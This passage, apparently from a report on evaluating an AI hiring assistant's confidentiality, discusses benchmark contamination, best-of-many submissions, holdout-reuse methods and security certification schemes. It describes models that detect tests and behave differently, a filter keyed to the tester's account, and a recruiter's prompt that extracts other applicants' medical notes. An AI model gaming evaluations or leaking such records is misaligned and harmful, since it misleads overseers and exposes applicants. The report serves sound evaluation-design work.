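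The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten public guardrail models, or filters that detect harmful requests. The best one overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of newly written ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points. The study did not measure disclosure of confidential information. The 145 new prompts were also subtler, with some presenting corporate espionage as ordinary business, so leakage may explain only part of the drop.

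### Training on the suite on purpose

A developer can train on the test itself to get a better score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a small model trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each of six capability benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 clean examples. On two of the six benchmarks, it beat a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

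Training on paraphrased test questions can raise scores as much as training on exact copies, and paraphrases are much harder to catch. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, split a reasoning benchmark in half, trained a model on reworded versions of one half and tested it on both. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, including the half the model had not trained on in any form. Accuracy stayed flat on a related benchmark, but the model was close to guessing on that one even before the training. When the researchers used paraphrases at the rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 in every 10,000 examples, the gain on unseen questions was still 10 to 11 points. Gains on other benchmarks were smaller. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the paraphrases they had found in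 real training data.

These were capability tests, but the result matters to any vendor that plans to rely on secret questions. If the vendor publishes 500 practice attacks and keeps 500 similar ones secret, a provider could train on the practice set and raise its score on the secret set without making the assistant any safer against other kinds of attack.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer trained on a test deliberately. In an experiment in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, researchers asked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for 66 computing tasks. An automated judge found that for 34 of them, the list included rules that appear only in the hidden tests, compared with 6 for the model's predecessor, Kimi K3. One task asked for a harmonisation in the style of Bach, and the model stated the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. It could have learned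 these ranges from textbooks, so this match proves little by itself, but the jump from 6 tasks to 34 is harder to explain that way.

Training on known attacks can be legitimate. If the hiring company learns that a certain wording extracts applicants' addresses, it ought to fix the fault, and the fix makes the assistant a little safer. But the attacks used in training are no longer a fair sample of what the assistant will face. The company can use the old questions to find and fix faults, then measure the result with new ones.

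### Submitting until a version passes

A provider can also benefit from a test without ever seeing the questions. Suppose a suite has 500 items and a pass mark of 97%, so a system has to pass at least 485. The assistant truly passes 95% of such items and should therefore fail. The number it passes in one attempt, X, varies by chance:

P(X ≥ 485) ≈ 0.0199, where X follows a binomial distribution with n = 500 and p = 0.95

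One attempt therefore succeeds about 2% of the time. If the provider makes 50 independent attempts and reports the best, the chance of a pass is

1 − (1 − 0.0199)^50 ≈ 0.63

The provider will probably be able to report a pass even though it has improved nothing. To bring the chance of such a pass back down to about 2%, the examiner would have to raise the pass mark to 98%. Alternatively, the examiner could hold the chance to about 6% by allowing only three attempts.

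The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Rerunning the test doesn't help a system that gives the same answers every time. But language models usually vary their answers, and a provider can submit slightly different versions, so real attempts are partly independent.

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

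To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap is within the margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a company that can pick the higher score gains from chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The Arena measures users' preferences, not confidentiality, but picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result of any test in the same way.

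Companies with many model versions on Arena also collected more of its users' questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

An examiner can answer many submissions while giving away little about the test. The Ladder method, from Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, works like this:

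1. The examiner computes the new submission's error rate on the hidden test.
2. If the rate beats the participant's previous best by more than a set margin, the examiner releases it, rounded.
3. Otherwise the examiner repeats the previous best, so the participant learns only that the change did not help enough.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against a simulated cheat who submits sets of random answers to 4,000 yes-or-no questions, keeps the sets that score well and combines them by majority vote. The combined answers scored well above chance on a conventional leaderboard, although they were no better than guessing on new questions. The Ladder's score stayed much closer to their true accuracy.

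*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a reusable holdout, a hidden test set that an examiner can safely use many times. The participant can see a training set but not the holdout. For each submission, the examiner compares the results on the two sets. If the difference is within a slightly randomised threshold, the examiner returns the training-set result, which tells the participant almost nothing new. Otherwise, the examiner returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. The examiner stops answering when the budget runs out. The guarantee that reuse is safe comes from differential privacy, which here protects the test questions instead of people's records. In a confidentiality test, public practice attacks could serve as the training set.

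These methods suit much larger tests than a typical suite. Blum and Hardt's worst-case error for k submissions and n test items is proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3). With 50 submissions and 500 items, that expression is about 0.2, ten times the gap between the assistant's true 95% and the 97% pass mark. Reducing it to 0.02 would take almost 500,000 items. Actual errors may be far smaller, but the Ladder can't be relied on to prevent a lucky pass on 500 items. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of items needed grows with the number of accounts a participant holds, so a provider could weaken the protection by submitting through several subsidiaries. Both methods also only help the score predict results on new questions from the same source, so neither helps predict how the assistant would handle a new kind of attack.

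### Volkswagen and the road test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in them that detected the official emissions test. In that test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published schedule of speeds. The software identified the test from signals such as steering position, speed and air pressure, then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

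Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions, because the cars did pass in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed it by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. From 2017, the European Union required on-road tests for new car models, with the route, traffic and weather varying within limits. It also kept the laboratory test, because a repeatable result allows a fair comparison between cars.

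A provider could build the same trick into an assistant with a few lines of code that apply a stricter filter to requests from the test vendor's account. Some models also detect tests without being programmed to, which Angulo and colleagues regard as a separate threat to the meaning of a score. An assessor could run the equivalent of a road test by attacking the product through ordinary recruiters' accounts, at unannounced times and between routine questions, and then comparing the answers with those from the suite run.

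### What the remedies can do

No single remedy covers all four problems.

| Remedy | Accidental leakage | Deliberate training | Repeated submission | Different behaviour under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | Prevents copying while they stay secret | Prevents exact copying, but not training on similar questions | No help | Little help |
| Rotation | Limits how long a leak matters | Same | Some help, if each attempt gets new questions | Little help |
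| Freshly generated questions | Helps, unless the pattern is familiar | Same | Some help | Little help |
| Marker strings | Help developers who look for them | No help | No help | No help |
| Limits on attempts | No help | Slow down learning from scores | Strong help | No help |
| Registration of versions | No help | No help | Strong help, if every result is on record | Shows which version the examiner tested |

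Angulo and colleagues sort leakage into five types and find that keeping the test set private prevents only one of them, the leak of the questions themselves. A vendor may still base secret questions on published attack collections that are already in the model's training data. New questions may follow an old pattern. An assistant with web access might look up the suite during the test.

Test questions also become less secret with use, because an examiner has to send them to the system and the provider may log them. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to companies' servers to test commercial models, so they held back a few problems in case the rest leaked.

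*AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, that includes privacy among its hazard categories. MLCommons keeps 12,000 official prompts secret and offers developers 12,000 practice prompts of the same kind. It also has reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set and use to check for overfitting. If a system does clearly worse on the reserve prompts than on the original official prompts, the original ones have probably leaked. The results of Spiesberger and colleagues suggest a weakness, since a developer who trains on the practice prompts may do better on both the official and reserve prompts.

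Generating new questions for each test goes further, and security certifiers already create some test inputs on demand. A program can change the names, numbers and wording every time. But the questions may all use the same trick, and a model that has learned to recognize it will refuse them all.

A marker string is a unique piece of text that a vendor puts in its test files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. OpenAI recommends using one along with password protection. Adding a marker takes little effort and is worth doing, but it relies on developers' honesty and doesn't catch questions that someone has quoted without the marker. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that even if a developer removes every original question, paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions may remain.

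Limiting attempts and registering versions are the most useful remedies for the effort they require. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. For a confidentiality test, the provider would register the exact model, system prompt, filters and settings before seeing any result, and the examiner would record every attempt. Registration also ties the score to a product, whereas nothing guaranteed that the version on the Arena's leaderboard was the one the public could use.

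### Secrecy and the provider's right to contest a test

A provider that fails a secret test can reasonably ask to know what the test covers, to reproduce the failure and to contest mistakes. Such mistakes are common, and OpenAI found many in two programming benchmarks because it could read the tests. It audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because a model often failed them, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of those 138. Some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the task never mentioned. Three experts had reviewed every task before release. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

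A program that scores a confidentiality suite may count an invented address as a disclosure, or a permitted answer as a breach because it lacks the employer's access rules. The hiring company would notice these errors and complain, but it has no reason to complain when the program misses a paraphrased secret and records a pass. If only the provider could contest results, only false failures would be corrected, so someone independent also needs to read the suite. Eriksson and colleagues argue more broadly that benchmarks should meet the same demands for transparency and fairness as AI systems.

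Article 44 of the AI Act gives the provider's side some support. It requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, and a provider can hardly appeal effectively against evidence it can't see.

A test vendor needs to keep only its unused questions secret. It can publish its method, the kinds of attack it covers, its scoring rules and some examples. After a failed test, it can show the provider the successful attacks and the system's answers, then retire those attacks. They are still valid evidence of the failure after the provider has seen them, so the vendor loses only the questions it discloses. It can also publish whole question sets after retiring them. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95% on it. The main drawback is the expense of continually writing new questions, which vendors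 would probably pass on to providers, including small ones.

This compromise assumes that an outsider runs the test. The hiring company assesses its own assistant, so if it runs the suite itself, it has the questions. It could give them to a team separate from the engineers, or pay a laboratory to run the suite and report only the results and the successful attacks. Internal control under the AI Act requires neither arrangement, and without one, an outsider has only the company's word that it did not train on the test.

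## How security certification schemes test against inventive attackers

Security certifiers have spent decades examining products that skilled people try to break. Their rules reflect how far they trust a list of known attacks, which is useful evidence on whether resisting listed attacks predicts resistance to unlisted ones. The schemes differ mainly in how much freedom examiners have to depart from prepared tests.

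| Scheme | What it covers | What the examiner does |
|---|---|---|
| Payment-card scanning | Internet-facing computers of businesses that handle card data | Runs a scanner that looks for known weaknesses |
| EN 18031 | Internet-connected radio equipment sold in the EU | Works through set requirements and assessment criteria |
| FIPS 140-3 | Cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts and signs data | Checks set requirements and gives the module fresh inputs |
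| Common Criteria | IT products such as smart cards and security chips | Looks for flaws and attacks the product, up to a stated level of effort |
| Threat-led testing | Large banks and other financial firms | Imitates current attackers against live systems |

### Scans and checklists

Payment-card scanning is the existing scheme most similar to a ready-made confidentiality suite. Under the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, an approved vendor scans a business's internet-facing systems. The business fails if the scanner finds a weakness that scores 4.0 or more on a ten-point severity scale. Vendors keep adding newly published weaknesses to their scanners, so the set of tests doesn't stay fixed for long. The standard also requires separate penetration tests, in which people try to break in, so the scan is one piece of evidence among several.

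EN 18031 is a set of three European standards on the cybersecurity of radio equipment, such as connected toys and payment devices. The legal requirements they support have applied since 1 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*. Citing standards in the Official Journal normally creates a presumption of conformity, but the Commission attached restrictions when it cited these.

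One restriction concerns passwords. ProductIP's *EN 18031* (2025) explains that two clauses of the first standard let users go without a password, which conflicts with the law's essential requirements. *EU Cybersecurity Harmonization (With Restrictions)*, a page by the test laboratory IB-Lenhardt, notes that another restriction excludes the sections headed "Rationale" and "Guidance" from the presumption of conformity.

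The restriction on software updates matters most for a fixed suite. The third standard, which covers equipment that handles money, sets out four ways to secure an update: digital signatures, secure communication, access control and other methods. The European Commission (2025) found that none of them is enough on its own for financial assets, and that the standard's assessment criteria "do not properly address the relevant authentication risks". The criteria in the clause on updates therefore confer no presumption of conformity, as quoted in Ezurio's *Understanding EU Commission Implementation of Decision (EU) 2025/138*.

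So a manufacturer could have followed the criteria exactly and still sold a device with inadequate protection. The Commission objected to the assessment method, and it could raise the same objection to a future AI standard that specified a weak test suite. IB-Lenhardt advises manufacturers whose devices fall under a restriction to consult a notified body, which brings back an outside examiner where the checklist is not enough.

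### Fresh inputs for a function with one right answer

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules. Its testing is conformance testing, in which a laboratory compares the module with a list of requirements and doesn't have to invent attacks. The laboratory checks, for example, who can use which functions, whether the module tests itself when it starts, and whether it erases keys properly. At the higher security levels, it also checks resistance to physical tampering.

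The module's algorithms undergo a separate test, which NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*, run by the US standards institute, describes. It works like this:

1. The laboratory tells NIST's server what the implementation supports, such as the message lengths that a hash function accepts. (A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint.)
2. The server generates inputs to match.
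3. The implementation processes the inputs, and the laboratory returns the outputs.
4. The server checks whether the outputs are correct.

NIST tests with new inputs but a fixed method, which it has no need to keep secret. Its *Automated Cryptographic Validation Test System Generators and Validators* (2022) offers the generating program to the public, and its *Accessing the ACVTS* describes a demonstration server where developers can practise. Only accredited laboratories can use the server that leads to a validation.

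Practice does no harm here because a hash function has exactly one correct output for each message, and the practical way to produce that output for an unseen message is to compute the function correctly, as required. The same is true for the kettle manufacturer who designs for the insulation test. Scoring is also simple, because the server only compares two strings of characters.

The result also generalises well to untested inputs. If an implementation gives a wrong output for a share f of inputs, the chance that n random inputs all miss the error is (1 − f)^n. If an error affects 1% of inputs, the chance that 500 random inputs all miss it is less than 1%. The same test would almost certainly miss an error that affects one input in a trillion, but an attacker who knew of the error could choose that input. Even in cryptography, then, random testing is better at finding ordinary mistakes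 than weaknesses an attacker would look for.

An attack on the hiring assistant has no single correct output to compare with, and a newly generated prompt may repeat an old trick. But the assistant's access-control code resembles a hash function, because the employer's rules determine whether any given recruiter may access any given applicant's file. The company could generate thousands of random recruiter-file pairs and check the code's decisions against the rules. This fixed method with fresh inputs would provide good evidence about the code, though it wouldn't show what the language model does with the files it receives.

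NIST requires algorithm testing before a module can receive FIPS validation, but validated algorithms alone are not enough to meet the standard.

### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) established the EU's version, EUCC. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats to it and the security requirements it claims to meet. A laboratory evaluates the product against those claims. A certification body, which must operate independently of the laboratory, then reviews the results and decides whether to certify the product. EUCC forbids self-assessment, so it would not permit the internal control that the AI Act allows for the hiring assistant.

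A certificate could still help a provider under the AI Act. Under Article 42(2), a high-risk system is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements that its certificate covers, if the certificate is from an EU cybersecurity scheme whose reference is in the Official Journal.

The Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which is also the international standard ISO/IEC 18045, gives evaluators their instructions. In it, "check" means to reach a verdict by simple comparison, without expertise, and "examine" means to reach one by analysis, using the evaluator's expertise. Comparing a suite score with a pass mark is checking, but the instructions for finding vulnerabilities mostly use "examine".

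The part that deals with attackers is vulnerability analysis, abbreviated AVA_VAN, which has five levels. At level 3 the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Confirm that the product under test has the configuration described in the security target, and that it is correctly installed and in a known state.
2. Search public sources for potential vulnerabilities, including research papers and conference proceedings.
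3. Study the product's design documents, user guidance and a selected part of its implementation, and form hypotheses about flaws. The evaluator considers ways to bypass the protection, tamper with it, attack it directly, monitor the product for secrets or exploit misuse.
4. Record the hypotheses worth testing, and the reasons for dropping any that the product's surroundings rule out.
5. Devise penetration tests for them and document each one in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.
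6. Carry out the tests and record the results.
7. Decide whether an attacker with the stated level of ability could exploit the product, and report any weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could use.

Common Criteria evaluators test adaptively. They may not be able to describe their search in advance, because one finding can lead to another. Two evaluators don't have to follow the same steps, but each must record what they did so that others can judge and repeat it. At levels 4 and 5, the search must follow a planned method that covers all the design evidence, though the evaluator still chooses the hypotheses.

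The evaluation also considers only attackers up to a set level of ability, so a buyer can learn which attackers it covered. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish certification body FMV, explains that a level 2 evaluation would not consider attacks that need an attacker of moderate or higher ability.

### Attack potential

Attack potential measures an attacker's ability. To calculate it, the evaluator takes the easiest known way to carry out an attack, scores it on five factors, and adds up the points.

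| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and exploit it | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight and 4 for up to a month; then 3 more for each of the next three months and 2 more for each of the two after that, which makes 17 at half a year; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
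| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is information the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement, and only a few people have "critical" knowledge. An "easy" window means less than a day of access, and a "moderate" one means less than a month. If the attacker can't get enough access, the attack counts as impossible in that setting.

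The total decides whether a successful attack is compatible with the level the manufacturer has claimed.

| Points for a successful attack | Attack potential needed | AVA_VAN levels the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | 1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

EUCC certificates at AVA_VAN level 1 or 2 have the assurance level "substantial", and those at levels 3 to 5 have the level "high".

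### Scoring an attack on the hiring assistant

Suppose a recruiter wants the medical notes of candidates for her colleagues' vacancies, and the assistant has no reliable limits on which files it can retrieve. After ten days of trying, she finds that it prints other people's notes when she asks it to compare her candidates with "typical applicants". She is familiar with attacks on language models but isn't a researcher. She has read the provider's integration manual, which customers receive under a non-disclosure agreement, and she uses a rented language model to help reword her requests.

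A week later, someone posts the successful wording online, and another recruiter copies it.

| Factor | First recruiter | Second recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Ten days: 2 | Minutes: 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 12 (Enhanced-Basic) | 1 (Basic) |

At 12 points, the attack rules out a "high" certificate but not a "substantial" one. At 1 point, it rules out both. The assistant is the same in both cases and only the public's knowledge of the attack has changed, so any statement about attack potential needs a date.

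The first total also depends on a debatable judgement about equipment. The Common Criteria methodology classes simple attack scripts as standard equipment and more extensive attack programs as specialised. If the evaluator classes the rented model and the software around it as specialised, the total rises to 16. The attack then requires Moderate potential, so the assistant could pass at level 3 and obtain a "high" certificate. The methodology states that its points are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may need to adjust them for a particular technology. An adjustment for AI would have to specify how to score an attacker who can rent skill by the hour.

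### Where the method fits AI badly

Common Criteria evaluators expect a test to give the same overall result when someone repeats it. Language models vary their answers, so an attack may work in only 5% of attempts. The basic method for scoring an attack's difficulty ignores whether it depends on an unlikely chance event, although an evaluator may cite that as a reason for a different rating. Rating an attack on an AI system as harder because a single attempt usually fails would often be too generous to the provider, since a program can repeat the attempt dozens of times within minutes. The evaluator should instead count the time needed for all the attempts.

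Forming hypotheses is also harder. An evaluator can often see from ordinary program code where it fails to check a user's permission, but the assistant's parameters are a long list of numbers, and reading them won't show which wording will extract a record. The evaluator can still learn a lot from the access rules, the filters and a description of the training data, but has to rely more on trial and error to find weaknesses in the model itself.

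In a worked example from the methodology, a system protects its accounts with codes of four to six digits, with no repeated digits or runs such as 7-6-5-4. Taking the worst case of four digits, the evaluator counts 5,026 possible codes. Because the system limits the number of guesses, the average successful attack takes about 42 hours. Nobody can count the possible wordings of a request to the hiring assistant in this way, so its evaluator can't calculate how long a search will take.

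Keeping the product in a known state is also difficult. If the hiring company uses a general-purpose model on its developer's servers, the developer might change the model between the evaluation and the sale. Under EUCC, the certificate holder promises to sell only products that are "strictly identical" to the certified one, and a provider can't honestly promise that if it can't keep the model from changing.

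EUCC also normally requires an evaluation method specific to the product type for certificates at levels 4 and 5. The two established product groups are smart cards and similar devices, and hardware with a protective casing, such as payment terminals. The hiring assistant belongs to neither. For other products, the European Commission allows exceptions only in justified cases, and a national authority must approve the proposed method. Levels 1 to 3 do not have this restriction, so an AI provider could in principle seek a "high" certificate at level 3.

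Attack potential can still be useful for AI. Adapted rating tables already exist for smart cards, and evaluators could produce one for language models, with rules for chance, query limits and rented attackers. The table would give evaluators who run adaptive tests a common way to report the effort behind a breach, which they now lack.

### Threat-led tests of banks

Threat-led penetration testing gives examiners the most freedom. The central banks' version is the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025), and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes such tests compulsory for selected financial firms. The European Central Bank (2025) explains in its guide for supervised banks that only DORA and its technical rules are binding, and that they take precedence over the framework. Significant banks must undergo a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's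 *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

Each test starts with specialists investigating who is currently likely to attack the bank and what methods those groups use. They write a report for that test alone, and the testers turn it into scenarios. If criminals have recently been phoning help desks to have passwords reset, for example, the testers may try that. A bank that faces different criminals will get a different test. The testers also have objectives, called "flags", which might include reaching a particular payment system.

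The European Commission's technical rules (2025) require testers to attack the bank's critical live systems. The attack phase must last at least 12 weeks, according to the website *DORA TLPT*, and the bank's defenders don't know that it is happening. The test can therefore show whether staff notice an attack and stop it. QA Financial's *Threat-led pentesting goes far beyond traditional compliance checks* describes the aim as a controlled test of detection, response and recovery as well as prevention.

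Two banks can't meaningfully compare their results, since they faced different attacks. The European Central Bank wants to standardise how testers carry out the tests. Under DORA, an authority then attests that the test followed the rules, not that the bank is secure. The test has no pass mark, but the bank has to plan how it will fix the weaknesses the testers found.

A small software company could not afford 12 weeks of this testing, and DORA does not require it of every financial firm. But the hiring company could copy the basic idea cheaply by paying a specialist to spend a few days researching the tricks that applicants and data thieves currently use on recruitment tools. The company would place a fictional applicant with an invented medical note in the live system, and the specialist would try to obtain the note through an ordinary recruiter's account. Obtaining it would clearly show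 that an attack had worked, without exposing a real person's data. The result would be hard to compare with another company's, but it would be evidence of how well the system resists current attacks.

### The ROCA flaw

Expert examiners miss flaws too. One of the worst cases involved Infineon, a German manufacturer whose security chips are in identity cards, computers and login keys. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that an Infineon software library generated weak RSA keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and RSA is secure only if nobody can recover them. Infineon's library chose primes with a particular structure that made them much easier to recover.

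An attacker needed only the public key, not physical access to the chip. The researchers estimated the computing cost at $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. They confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number could be a hundred or a thousand times higher. The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under Common Criteria and under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. Infineon replied that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had certified the key-generation function and that nobody had known of a mathematical weakness in it.

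Each of these keys encrypted and decrypted correctly, so a test that compared outputs with right answers could not detect the problem. Nemec and colleagues noticed it through statistical analysis of a large number of keys that they had exported from various smart cards. The assistant's answers could likewise look harmless one at a time but together show whose application was in the training data, and a suite that scores each answer separately would miss this.

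The scope of the evaluation may be one reason the flaw was missed. Under the current Common Criteria methodology, vulnerability analysis excludes attacks that rely on weaknesses in a cryptographic algorithm. Evaluators check in another part of the evaluation that the developer has implemented the algorithm correctly. A poor method of choosing primes falls near the boundary between the two, where it is easy to overlook.

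### The EUCLEAK flaw

Infineon was also the manufacturer in the second case. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) broke the digital signatures of the YubiKey 5, a hardware key widely used for logging in to websites. The time its Infineon chip took for one calculation varied slightly with a secret number. By measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes, an attacker could gather enough information to work out the signing key and clone the device.

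The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the two highest AVA_VAN levels. Roche's basic equipment cost about €10,000. The attacker also had to open the device's case and, for some accounts, needed the owner's password. Roche therefore advised people to keep using the keys, since they still protect against phishing. Infineon developed a patch, and heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that other certified products had to be recertified with updated software.

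Roche's attack can be scored on the general scale, although smart-card evaluators use their own version. The project lasted two years, which adds 19 points for time. An expert (6) used public information (0), brief access (1) and specialised equipment (4), for a total of 30. That is Beyond High, so the attack would not contradict even a level 5 certificate. But the two years included long pauses. If the actual work took three months, time adds only 10 points, the total falls to 21, and the chip fails level 5. Once Roche had published the method, an expert who could repeat it within a month would score 15, and the chip would fail level 4 as well. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group set out to reproduce the attack.

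The 80 missed opportunities are still embarrassing. If the searches had been independent, each would probably have had less than a 4% chance of finding the flaw (the 95% upper bound for 80 failures). But they were probably far from independent, because the evaluators saw versions of the same library, could build on earlier results and shared the profession's assumptions. As far as Roche knew, nobody had shown before that this method of calculation was vulnerable to such measurements, and a 2020 research paper described it as considered safe in that setting.

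These two cases don't show how often certification fails. They are well known because the flaws reached customers, and flaws that evaluators find before a product goes on sale rarely make the news. The cases do show that a product can pass testing by adaptive experts and still be insecure. They don't show that a fixed suite would do as well, because a 2010 list of known attacks is very unlikely to have included either of these. Outside researchers found both by studying the products and following up something odd, which an examiner limited to a fixed suite can't do.

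### Cost, delay and narrow certificates

The main complaint about examiner-led certification is that it is slow. Roche, who otherwise respects the laboratories, calls the evaluations "tedious and extremely time consuming" and says that the delays leave manufacturers selling hardware that may seem outdated. Such delays are tolerable for a chip with a few simple functions, but an AI provider that changes its model every month might receive a certificate for a product it no longer sells.

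EUCC lets a laboratory reuse results from earlier certifications, and a manufacturer can build on a component that already has a certificate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) amended the rules on certifying a series of related products and on keeping assurance up to date when a product changes. For cryptographic algorithms, NIST's *ACVP Protocol* (2024) describes automated validation fast enough for normal development cycles, so that manufacturers can release validated security fixes sooner.

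Reusing an earlier evaluation saves money because evaluators don't repeat work, but repeating the work might reveal an error in the first evaluation. If 20 hiring tools use the same general-purpose model and every laboratory relies on one early report about it, a single mistake in that report affects all 20. Some of the money saved would be well spent on a fresh search by different people.

Automation helps mostly with tests that have an exact right answer, such as those for the access-control code, and much less in searching for new attacks on the model.

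A certificate may also cover less than buyers think. The applicant can write its own security target, so the hiring company might define its product as the recruiters' chat window and make no claim about the fine-tuning records. Even an honest and thorough evaluation would then not cover those records. EUCC requires the certificate or its accompanying report to state whether the certification covers the whole product or only parts of it. The label shows the assurance level, but the details are behind a QR code that an employer may never scan.

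A protection profile can reduce this problem by setting certified security requirements for a whole category of product, so that each manufacturer doesn't choose its own. A profile for recruitment tools could require every manufacturer seeking certification to make claims about all four of the assistant's secrets. Under EUCC, only a public body, or a certification body with a national authority's approval, may certify a profile. The drafters would still have to decide which threats to include, but employers and job applicants' representatives could read the profile and object.

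Fixed-time evaluation may be the most promising format for a small company. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes EN 17640, a European standard that sets the evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task, so that a scheme can plan the total time. The standard also includes a method for calculating attack potential. An evaluator with, say, ten days would spend them on the hiring assistant's most likely weaknesses and choose attacks as the work went on. The company would know the price beforehand, and competing products would receive similar effort. Ten days would not have uncovered EUCLEAK and might not uncover a subtle way to extract the fine-tuning records, so the evaluators would need to report how long they searched and what they did not try.

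## What laboratory accreditation vouches for

The fourth premise is that whoever runs the fixed suite is competent and impartial. A fixed suite, like a ten-day evaluation, is worth little if the evaluators lack the skill to find anything or would prefer the product to pass. Accreditation is the usual evidence of competence and impartiality.

### From the accreditation body to the product

Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which examines a laboratory or certifier against an international standard and attests that it is competent for a particular activity. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, describe these bodies as non-profit public authorities. An accredited laboratory then tests products, and a certifier may use the laboratory's report when it decides whether to certify one. The accreditation bodies also evaluate each other through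 an association called European co-operation for Accreditation (EA).

The accreditation body examines the laboratory, not the hiring assistant. It watches the laboratory's staff at work, reads their records and lists the activities it approves in a document called the scope, which can be narrow. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* describes a laboratory that attacks biometric systems. Its French accreditation covers attacks with fake fingerprints and faces, attacks that inject false data, and the accuracy of face recognition, each under a named standard. This accreditation provides no evidence about whether the laboratory is also good at attacking chatbots.

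### Four kinds of assessor

| Standard | Who it applies to | What they could do for the hiring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Run attacks and report how many succeed |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examine the design and the access rules, using professional judgement |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | Check that the company has working procedures, for example for handling reported disclosures |
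| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Review all the evidence and decide whether to certify the assistant |

A certifier under ISO/IEC 17065 that does its own testing must also meet the relevant requirements of ISO/IEC 17025. Someone who took no part in the evaluation must review the results before the certifier decides whether to certify.

Buyers will also come across certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates beyond those in ISO/IEC 17021-1, including what their auditors need to know about AI. The hiring company can use an accredited certificate to show that a qualified auditor found its management system in order. The auditor may have looked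 at the assistant as an example of how the procedures work, but certification does not require anyone to attack it.

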